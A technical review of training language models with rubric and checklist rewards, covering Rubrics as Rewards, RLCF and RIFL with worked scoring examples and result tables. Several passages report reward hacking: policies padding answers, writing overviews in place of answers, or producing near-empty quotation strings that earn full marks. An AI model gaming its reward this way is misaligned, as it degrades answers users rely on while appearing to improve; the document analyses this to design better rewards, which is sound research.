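# Model-written rubrics and checklists as rewards for open-ended tasks

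## How a list of criteria becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests. A program can't check medical advice, essays or research reports this way. One alternative is to list criteria for a good answer, have a second language model decide which of them an answer meets, and turn those decisions into a score. The list is called a rubric, or a checklist if it is made of yes-or-no questions, which are often drawn from the user's instruction. People can write rubrics, but training takes thousands of them, so researchers increasingly use language models to write them as well as to apply them.

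The policy is the model being trained. The rubric writer, a model or a person, produces the criteria, and the grader (some papers say verifier or judge) decides whether an answer meets each one. The rubric reward is the resulting number, usually between 0 and 1. Most policies in the published experiments are small by current standards, and the largest systems may respond differently to such rewards.

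### From fixed principles to criteria for each prompt

Written standards were used in training before rubrics were. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which of two answers to a prompt was better by that principle. They trained another model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used its score as the reward. They drew from the same principles for every prompt and did not score answers on each principle separately.

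Bai and colleagues saw an early form of the problem with such rewards in the same work. When they trained the policy for too long, it added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though they judged this by reading answers and did not measure it.

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, with separate criteria for each conversation. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues. Few projects can pay for that much expert time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to write criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science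 prompts, then used those criteria to train a policy.

### The pipeline

A model writes the rubrics before training begins. In the medical half of *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o received each question and a trusted reference answer to draw criteria from. Its instructions called for 7 to 20 items, each understandable without outside knowledge and labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake or omission). The finished rubrics averaged 7.5 items.

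During training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then graded each answer by marking every criterion as met or not met. With an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, each prompt required about 120 decisions, so a cheap grader is useful.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm usually used to train a model on these rewards. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

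Since only the comparison between answers counts, a criterion that all 16 answers meet adds the same amount to each reward and has no effect on training. The comparison also needs a reasonable number of answers, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt than older methods did. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same credit, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as the correct ones around it.

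### The formula, and what happens to negative criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* gives the standard calculation:

**rubric reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights**

Dividing by the total keeps a prompt with twenty criteria on the same scale as a prompt with seven. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward for mathematics or code. *RISE-RL* (2026) still uses it with GRPO, but notes that a single number doesn't show which important criteria the policy keeps missing.

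Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of calculating a score from the individual criteria. This avoids hand-set weights, but it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the grader.

There are two common ways to score negative criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* words pitfalls positively in its training runs, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns credit for avoiding the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the other approach, in which the fault itself is the criterion and has a negative weight. The weighted sum is then divided by the total of the positive weights alone and clipped to the range from 0 to 1. *CoCA* (2026) divides in the same way but does not clip the result.

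These conventions differ less than they appear to. If a fault has weight *p*, an answer that avoids it scores *p* more than one that commits it, whether the criterion is worded positively (*p* versus 0) or given a negative weight (0 versus −*p*). The different divisor only rescales all the rewards for that prompt, and GRPO undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation. *MetaRubric* (2026) covers both conventions with one general formula that subtracts a fixed offset. Cutting off scores at zero does make a difference, because two answers that both fall below zero then get the same reward, even if one is much worse.

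*V-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit from the positive criteria when a pitfall is confirmed. An answer therefore can't make up for a serious fault by doing well on other criteria, as it could under a plain weighted sum.

### A worked example

Gunjal and colleagues print in full a rubric for a question about a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the usual formula yields 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but a safe start is a partial correction of about 150 mEq. This example illustrates scoring and is not treatment advice.

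The printed rubric has numerical weights from 5 down to −1. For training, the researchers replaced such numbers with one weight per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The printed pitfall describes a fault, which is failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection when giving the full calculated amount. Because the training weight is positive, the pitfall has to be reworded so that an answer meets it by mentioning those risks. A grader that applied the positive weight to the printed wording would award 0.9 for leaving the warning out.

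Three invented answers serve as examples. A terse one gives the formula and its result, recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, and explains that correcting fully at once risks overshooting. A long one covers every item but adds a false claim about an unrelated drug. An evasive one covers everything except the dose to give.

| Criterion | Weight | Terse, sound | Long, with a false claim | Evasive, no dose |
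|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula (Essential) | 1.0 | met | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (Essential) | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial (Important) | 0.7 | met | met | met |
| Shows the calculation step by step (Important) | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
| Works in the patient's weight and blood values (Important) | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
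| Interprets the base deficit (Optional) | 0.3 | not met | met | met |
| Mentions the overcorrection risk (Pitfall, turned round) | 0.9 | met | met | met |
| **Sum of weights met, out of 5.3** | | **3.6** | **5.3** | **4.3** |
| **Rubric reward** | | **0.68** | **1.00** | **0.81** |

The evasive answer scores higher than the terse one, although it never answers the question. The rubric writer's instructions describe an Essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce that. The dose is worth 1.0 out of 5.3, and three less important items more than make up for leaving it out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this kind of compensation as an opportunity for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

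The long answer gets a perfect score for a different reason. All seven criteria, including the inverted pitfall, are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. The list has no absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim. Adding material can therefore raise an answer's score but not lower it, provided the answer does not contradict itself on the points the rubric covers.

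If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their average score would be 0.83. The long answer would score 0.17 above it, the evasive one 0.02 below and the terse one 0.15 below, so the update would push hardest against the terse answer, which a busy doctor might well prefer. One such group does little harm, but false claims may be more common in high-scoring answers, because a policy that learns to write more to meet more criteria also has more chances to be wrong. Their effect would then not average out over many prompts, as it would if they were equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

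### Two places where the reward can fail

The false claim in the long answer is a case of rubric omission. Something that matters to quality has no criterion, so even a perfect grader cannot penalise it. Grader error is a separate failure, in which the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. If the grader had accepted "780 mEq" in the terse answer as a step-by-step calculation, the reward would have risen by 0.7/5.3, or about 0.13, for steps the answer does not show. *MetaRubric* tests for this by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the grader still gives credit.

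*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its experiments on the same division between gaps in the rubric and errors by the grader, which need different fixes. A stronger grader won't make up for a missing criterion. If the grader gives credit for the right vocabulary, adding criteria to the rubric doesn't solve the problem. Both also affect training differently from random grading mistakes, which largely cancel over many answers. When the same phrase triggers a mistake every time, the policy can learn to produce that phrase.

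Fixing an omission in a rubric can also make grading harder. The obvious fix for the bicarbonate rubric is to add a general item such as "contains no false claims", and *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a comparison run with generic items like this. But to mark that item correctly, the grader has to spot any medical error without a list of facts to check against, whereas it only has to find a number to mark "recommends about 150 mEq".

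GRPO can also magnify small grading mistakes. When all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any remaining difference, which may come from a single wrong mark. *CoCA* omits this division to avoid giving such groups too much weight.

The training reward keeps rising during both failures, so detecting them requires an outside measure of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a signal that depends on neither the training grader nor its rubrics.

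### Three kinds of agreement with experts

Expert judgment is the natural outside check on a rubric reward, but a claim that the reward "agrees with experts" can refer to agreement on which criteria matter, on whether an answer meets a given criterion, or on which of two answers is better overall. A doctor could accept all seven bicarbonate criteria and every mark in the table and still choose the terse answer.

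Agreement on which criteria matter depends only on the rubric. Researchers test it by comparing model-written criteria with expert-written criteria for the same task, or by swapping one set for the other and checking whether judgements improve. RubricBench, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues review, uses the second method.

To test how well a grader judges whether answers meet a criterion, researchers keep the rubric fixed and compare the grader's verdicts with those of experts. Experts also disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.512. *JHealthBench-L* also compared model graders with physicians on 52 cases from the public HealthBench data, using a score that weights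 "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1. On this small sample, the graders agreed with the physicians somewhat less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728).

Agreement of this kind also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, compared two groups of physicians who marked the same answers from 23 model runs. For the three models on which the groups agreed best, 5.3% to 6.5% of cases fell below 0.6 on a similar agreement score, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the policy's answers change during training, a grader validated on the untrained model's answers may do worse on those of the trained model.

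Users care most about which answer is better overall, and a grader can mark single criteria well but still get this wrong. The starkest figures in the survey by Chen and colleagues come from JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks. Rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the quality ranking of the answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing the answers in pairs reached 0.908. Legal work may be unusually ill-suited to itemised marking, and one benchmark cannot show how far the result applies to medicine or science. But GRPO learns from the order of the answers within a group and the gaps between their scores, so a reward that gets most single criteria right and the order wrong will still train the policy in the wrong direction.

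## Rubrics written from reference answers in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., Scale AI, July 2025; ICLR 2026) found that a policy trained on model-written rubrics scored slightly higher on HealthBench than one trained on physicians' rubrics. But the model that wrote the rubrics had a reference answer for every question, and the score fell when it wrote them without reference answers.

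### What the rubric writer had to work from

About half of the medical prompts concern diagnosis, 16% treatment, and 1.9% medical ethics. The largest science topics are general chemistry and quantum mechanics, at 15.3% each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the science ones. Both domains used the same policy (Qwen2.5-7B) and grader (GPT-4o-mini), and each run lasted 300 training steps.

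Gunjal and colleagues required the rubric criteria to be based on expert guidance, which in practice meant the reference answer. Together, the criteria had to cover several aspects of quality, such as facts, reasoning, tone and common mistakes. Each criterion also had to be self-contained and have a level of importance.

The rubric writer's instructions include a sample criterion that gives credit for naming a particular kind of CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. GPT-4o-mini can check an answer against this criterion even if it couldn't identify the best scan itself. The medical knowledge has to come from the rubric writer or the reference answer, and a mistake in either becomes part of the reward.

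"Expert guidance" is a loose term here, because the reference answer can come from a human expert or a stronger language model, according to Scale AI's web summary of the work by Gunjal and colleagues.

Many of the questions also seem to have a single right answer. The rubric writer's instructions refer repeatedly to multiple-choice options, and one suggested item rewards a clear statement that "The final answer is (B)". In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the medical set for concentrating on exam-style questions without basing the evaluation on physicians' practical expertise. A reference answer to an exam question contains most of what belongs in a rubric, but a parent's question about a child's fever may have several good answers, and using a rubric drawn from one of them can result in lower scores for the others.

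### One verdict per criterion, or one rating for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the single rating from 1 to 10 implicit aggregation. For the single rating, they instruct the grader to consider the criteria together and give lower ratings to answers that violate several of them.

Scale AI reports in its summary that implicit aggregation was consistently more effective, and that a policy trained with it scored 31.9% on HealthBench-1k, a subset of HealthBench, compared with 24.9% for a policy trained on a plain 1–10 rating with no rubric. That is a relative gain of 28%. In the conference version, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 31% over such ratings.

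Implicit aggregation may have done better because a grader who sees the whole list can treat a missing essential as decisive. In the bicarbonate example, it could give the answer with no dose a 2 out of 10, whereas the weighted sum came to 0.81. Better weights might not have the same effect. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither weighting nor a hierarchical combination consistently improved accuracy, and with one grader the gain from weighting was 0.27 percentage points. This suggests that adjusting the weights is an unpromising way to improve results. But the experiment concerned evaluation, not training, and did not test asking the grader for one overall rating, so it can't explain why implicit aggregation did better.

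A single rating also has drawbacks. With 16 answers and ten possible ratings, at least two answers to every prompt must tie. More importantly, nobody can tell from the number which criteria raised or lowered it. An earlier version of *Rubrics as Rewards* presents rubrics as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models because developers can trace the reward to readable criteria. They can do this with explicit aggregation, but the better-performing method returns only a number. The same version acknowledges that the researchers ran no controlled analysis of reward hacking, although Scale AI's summary calls the method "particularly useful" against it.

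Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics help weaker graders. They trained policies with four different graders, once with rubrics and implicit aggregation and once with a plain rating, and reported these scores:

| Grader | Plain 1–10 rating | With a rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
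| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The rubric helped most with the smallest grader, as the claim would predict, but made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter one. The paper also describes the rubric scores as more consistent across graders, but the evidence for this is weak because they span 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the plain ratings.

A second experiment tested the graders without training a policy. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 HealthBench questions with ideal answers vetted by clinicians and had o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated information. They then checked whether graders preferred the original. According to Scale AI's summary, even small graders did well with rubrics, and rubrics based on reference answers did better than rubrics written without them. The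 test probably favours reference-based rubrics. If the criteria came from the same ideal answer that the grader had to recognise, deleting a fact from that answer would leave a criterion unmet. Two answers by different authors, each with its own strengths, are harder to rank.

### Physicians' rubrics against model-written ones

To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench itself, since physicians had already written criteria for it. They split about 3,500 conversations into training and test sets. All three policies trained on rubrics used implicit aggregation.

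| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Comparing four of these rows separates the value of the reference answer from that of the rubric. Compared with a plain rating, giving the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and giving it a model-written rubric added 8.1. A rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0 points, less than the 15.9-point sum of the two separate gains, so they seem to overlap. For a developer who already has reference answers, the relevant gain from turning them into rubrics is 4.2 points, or about 13%. The headline 31% is the gain over plain ratings.

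Rubrics written without reference answers have almost no advantage over the reference-based rating. An earlier version of the paper says that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that rating, but the method scores 32.0% and the rating 31.7%.

Imitation did worst, even though it used expert answers directly. Lyu and colleagues had a similar problem training Qwen3-4B, another small open model, to imitate 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written with the HealthBench criteria in view. The model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no sustained improvement on 2,000 questions held back for testing. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) offer a reasonable explanation in *Health-SCORE*: a reference answer is only one example of a good response, while criteria describe what a good response needs and leave the wording open.

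The comparison also gives some support to the criticism of exam-style questions. Implicit aggregation reached 31.9% after training on the large medical set and 35.9% after training on fewer than 3,500 HealthBench conversations. The rubric writers also differed, and the test questions may have too, so the training questions may not explain the whole gap. Still, it suggests that questions resembling the test helped more than a larger number of questions that didn't.

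### The choice of rubric writer

Gunjal and colleagues then asked how much the rubric writer's ability matters. They had six models write rubrics without reference answers for about 4,000 HealthBench conversations, trained a policy on each set of rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-1k.

| Rubric writer, no reference answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
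| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

The paper concludes that larger or more capable models generally write better rubrics. GPT-4o came first, but only 3.1 points separated the best model from the worst, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished ahead of the 32-billion one.

GPT-4o's result complicates the case for reference answers. The rubrics it wrote without them came within 0.6 points of the human-written ones and within 1.7 points of those o3-mini wrote with references. The drop from 35.9% to 32.0% in the main comparison may therefore be partly due to o3-mini, which seems to have written that set of rubrics. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these runs don't show how much a stronger rubric writer would still gain from a reference answer.

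The result for Qwen-7B is more surprising. A model of that size has limited medical knowledge, yet the rubrics it wrote produced a policy about 8 points better than the one trained on a plain rating. One possible explanation is that almost any list of specific things to look for helps a grader tell better answers from worse ones. Another is that HealthBench also scores answers against lists of criteria, so a policy that learned from any rubric to cover more points would probably meet more of the physicians' criteria.

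GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, helps to separate these explanations because covering more points earns no extra credit on it. The largest relative gain over plain ratings there was 7%, which would be about five more correct answers if the baseline policy answered a third of the questions correctly. The smaller gain fits the idea that part of the HealthBench improvement comes from coverage, although science questions may also be harder for a small model to improve on.

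### Why generic criteria did worse

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy using the same four criteria for every prompt: an answer should be free of factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. This policy did worse than those trained on criteria specific to each prompt.

All four criteria are reasonable, but the grader still has to work out what would count as an error or an essential part for a given question. A weak grader may judge 16 fluent answers all accurate and complete, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With implicit aggregation, a generic rubric is close to a plain 1–10 rating with a short definition of quality.

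Reusable criteria can work better when they are more specific. Yang and colleagues grouped physicians' HealthBench criteria by meaning and, with the help of domain experts, reduced them to 29 general ones. One is that an answer should not invent facts the available evidence doesn't support. For each prompt, a language model rated the relevance of every criterion on a five-point scale, and the reward used only the relevant ones. When scored on human-written rubrics for individual prompts, the resulting policies were competitive with policies trained on such rubrics. Applying all 29 criteria to every prompt weakened the training signal because the irrelevant ones added noise.

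So criteria can be useful without being unique to a prompt, but they do have to apply to it. The 29 criteria also condense physicians' judgements about the kind of task the policies were then trained on, while the four sentences about accuracy and concision contain no comparable expertise.

### The missing effect of negative criteria

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items (the negative criteria) from the rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. This figure comes from a separate set of runs, so it isn't comparable with the 35.9% above.

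The researchers suggest that a model struggles to foresee which errors matter. A correct answer is a good guide to what a response should contain, but it is little help in predicting the many ways a response could go wrong. Someone who has taught medical students knows which mistakes they make, but the rubric writer had to guess the policy's mistakes because it saw only a question and a reference answer.

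The instructions for writing pitfalls may also have contributed. They require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalises an omission, and it often repeats a positive criterion in reverse. For example, the instructions include a pitfall for failing to identify (B) as the correct answer, but they also call for an Essential item that credits stating (B). Removing such a pitfall loses no information and only makes the point count slightly less. A "Recommends" pitfall can penalise a harmful suggestion, but only if the writer guesses the suggestion in advance. Since the medical rubrics contain only about one pitfall each, a poor guess leaves a rubric with no penalty for errors.

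Removing the pitfalls may instead have changed the answers in ways the average score didn't reflect. A policy could make more false claims and offset the loss by including more of what the physicians asked for, and the average would stay the same. Counting false statements separately before and after the removal would reveal such a change. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence about these particular pitfalls than about negative criteria in general.

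### How closely the model-written rubrics match human ones

The claim that model-written rubrics are as good as human ones rests on two scores, 35.9% with the model's rubrics and 34.8% with the physicians'. The table gives a single score for each method, without error bars or repeated training runs. If scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumption, but a plausible one for scores that mostly fall between 0 and 1), the average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about one percentage point. Differences between training runs would add to that. The 1.1-point gap is therefore no reason to think that the model's rubrics were better, and the comparison could also have missed a real advantage of a point or two for the physicians' rubrics.

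The human-written rubrics did not outperform the model-written ones, even though they came from the same project as the rubrics used in the test, which should have given them an advantage. This result favours the model-written rubrics, but the format may have put the human-written ones at a disadvantage. HealthBench's criteria were written for graders to mark one at a time, while in this experiment GPT-4o-mini read the whole list and gave one rating. The human-written rubrics might have done better with explicit aggregation, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

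"Model-written" also needs some qualification, because on HealthBench the model derived its criteria from ideal answers that licensed clinicians had vetted. This saves physicians' time, but those reference answers already contained much of the expertise. For a field without good reference answers, the closer comparison is between 32.0% and 34.8%, or between 34.2% and 34.8% when GPT-4o writes the criteria.

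All of these figures are also rubric scores. A model grader marks the trained policy's answers against physicians' criteria. Training used the same basic method, so the test could miss the same flaws. The paper reports no comparison in which physicians chose between the two policies' answers. An earlier version claims better alignment with human preferences, but its evidence is the experiment with o3's deliberately worsened answers, which did not involve the trained policies.

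Such a comparison would take some effort, because physicians often disagree. Lyu and colleagues asked three physicians to choose between two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of them (kappa 0.47). The comparison is still feasible, because if physicians preferred one policy's answers 55% of the time, about 800 independent judgments would usually be enough to detect it, far fewer than Lyu and colleagues collected.

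## Checklists drawn from the user's instructions

The medical rubrics owed much of their value to reference answers, because without one the rubric writer had to know the medicine. A detailed request already contains some of what the rubric writer needs. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an expert's checklist for a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks. Among other things, the answer must recommend five to eight hikes, order them from shortest to longest, give times in hours and minutes, and put each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. Writing these items takes no knowledge of hiking, and a grader can check most of them from the answer alone.

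Penalising an answer for missing something is also fairer when the user asked for it. A user who asks for times in a fixed format is unlikely to prefer an answer that ignores it.

### Extracting the checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They define an answer as acceptable if and only if it gets a "yes" on every item, so a checklist has to cover most of what matters, and each item has to follow from the instruction. They also wanted each item to be objective and deal with only one thing.

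The simplest method is to give a model the instruction and ask for a checklist. The researchers worried that this would only repeat the instruction in pieces, so they also tried first showing the model flawed answers to each instruction, written by four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways such answers could fail and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. It could look at examples of the mistakes that the medical rubric writers had to guess a policy would make.

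The researchers compared the two methods on InFoBench, a benchmark that breaks instructions into separate requirements. In a manual evaluation of checklists for 50 instructions, they preferred the ones based on flawed answers 56% of the time and the direct ones 38% of the time. With GPT-4o as the judge on all 500 instructions, the the figures were 51.2% and 40.6%. The checklists based on flawed answers scored higher than the direct ones on comprehensiveness in the manual evaluation (82.0 vs. 74.0) but lower in GPT-4o's (64.8 vs. 69.2). The paper describes the trends as consistent, but these figures leave it unclear whether using flawed answers makes checklists more comprehensive.

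These checklists produced better policies than direct ones. On FollowBench, which measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in a prompt, the policy scored 75.3% with these checklists and 72.8% with direct ones. On IFEval, where programs check simple constraints such as length and format, training with direct checklists left the policy slightly worse than before on all four measures. There was almost no difference on InFoBench.

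In early experiments, policies also sometimes hacked the reward by writing a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, perhaps because an overview can touch on every item in a checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. They don't report how much this helped.

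### Scoring the items

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every item. Single scores vary a lot, so RLCF samples 25 and averages them. Because language models are bad at checks such as counting letters, the model also writes a short Python program for any item that code can verify exactly, such as whether a text contains Arabic. The prompt for writing these programs forbids approximation and recommends declining to write one 95% of the time. A program's result counts as 0 or 100, and RLCF averages it with the model's score for that item.

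One example in the paper is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The checklist has two items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. One candidate answer is correct, and the other is a jumble of fragments from several languages. Without a checklist, the 72-billion-parameter model gave both answers 100. The program also gave both 100. With the checklist, the model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

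Programs are much riskier when they supply the whole reward. *LIFT* (2026) describes a training run on Qwen2.5-7B in which the reward checked only word-level constraints, not whether the answer addressed the question. By step 390, the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 18, and 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for quotations nested three deep, and an answer that was mostly quotation marks and numbers received full marks.

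Adding model-graded criteria may not fully close the gap. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that policies learn to exploit programs and criteria even when the two are combined, and adds a separate check on whether the answer fulfils the intent of the instruction. An answer must pass all three to earn a reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that such remedies require running another model throughout training.

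### From scores to preference pairs

RLCF trains the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer's overall score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labeled the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". DPO then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

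The total no longer matches the paper's definition of a checklist, because an answer that fails an item can still be "chosen" if the other answer is worse. This is reasonable for a comparison, but it means the policy sometimes learns from answers that are unacceptable under the checklist.

With DPO, the policy's answers are all sampled before training starts, so it can't find a way to exploit the grader during training and then use it more and more. RLCF's results are therefore weak evidence about how the same checklists would hold up under GRPO, which the researchers left for future work. The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the 130,000 pairs took about four days on eight H100 chips. Sampling five scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

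### Checklists against learned reward models

The usual alternative is a reward model, trained on people's choices between answers to give any answer a single score. Viswanathan and colleagues used two well-regarded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose preference pairs for the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In another run, they chose the pairs with the 72-billion-parameter grader, using almost the same prompt but no checklist.

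| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Same grader, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

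The IFEval rows give the percentage of prompts with every constraint met, and the loose version ignores minor formatting differences. The requests in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are more ordinary, and the scores measure how often a model judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's.

Only the checklists improved every score, though the gain on strict IFEval was just 0.1 points. Both reward models raised scores on InFoBench but lowered them on FollowBench and strict IFEval. On the two benchmarks of ordinary requests, however, Skywork beat the checklists. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for answer length. The claim in the paper's title holds for prompts with explicit constraints, but a good reward model can do better when answers are judged on overall preference.

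The best evidence for checklists is the comparison with the last column. Using the same grader without a checklist lowered the InFoBench score by 2.0 points, while using it with one raised the score by 6.0. The improvement therefore can't come only from having a larger model choose the pairs. As with HealthBench, though, the test resembles the training, because InFoBench and FollowBench also score answers requirement by requirement. IFEval is a useful check because programs do the scoring, and its gains were smaller.

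Another example from the paper may help explain Skywork's lead on ordinary requests. Two answers to a request for a sentence with the word "dense" both use the word and are grammatical, so the checklist grader scores them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork scores them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models are too sensitive to wording. But the sentence Skywork scores lower describes "a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation", which is redundant, and many readers would prefer the other one. A checklist that covers only what the user asked for can't reward the better-written answer when both meet the request.

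The reward models were also better at predicting preferences. RewardBench contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. On its safety questions, checklist scores ranked the better answer higher 71.4% of the time, against 90.5% for ArmoRM and 93.0% for Skywork. This is probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request mostly lists ways of fulfilling it, so a refusal fails the items. The researchers say that RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training.

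In the conference version, Viswanathan and colleagues report that checklists also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Both are also small models already trained to follow instructions. When they started from a Qwen model without that training, imitating WildChat answers worked better on FollowBench than RLCF did (55.8% to 51.7%).

### A rubric writer and grader trained on expert data

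RLCF uses off-the-shelf models to write and grade its checklists. For Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained both the checklist writer and the grader on expert data. Their policy, Llama 4 Maverick, is far larger than the Qwen policies. Experts wrote both the prompts and the criteria for the 1,645 conversations in the AdvancedIF benchmark.

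They fine-tuned a copy of Maverick to write rubrics, training it on thousands of expert examples. They then had a second language model compare the rubric writer's criteria, by meaning, with those that experts had written for prompts held back from training. F1 combines the share of the rubric writer's criteria that experts also wrote with the share of the experts' criteria that the rubric writer included. It rose from 0.639 to 0.790 with fine-tuning. If the two shares were equal, the fine-tuned model would still miss about a fifth of the experts' criteria.

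The grader, another copy of Maverick, was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate experts' criterion-by-criterion verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts then rewarded it for the proportion of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 against expert verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training. Because o3-mini also grades the benchmark, its errors affect the reported gains, but using a different grader for testing makes it less likely that the policy scores well by exploiting quirks of the training grader.

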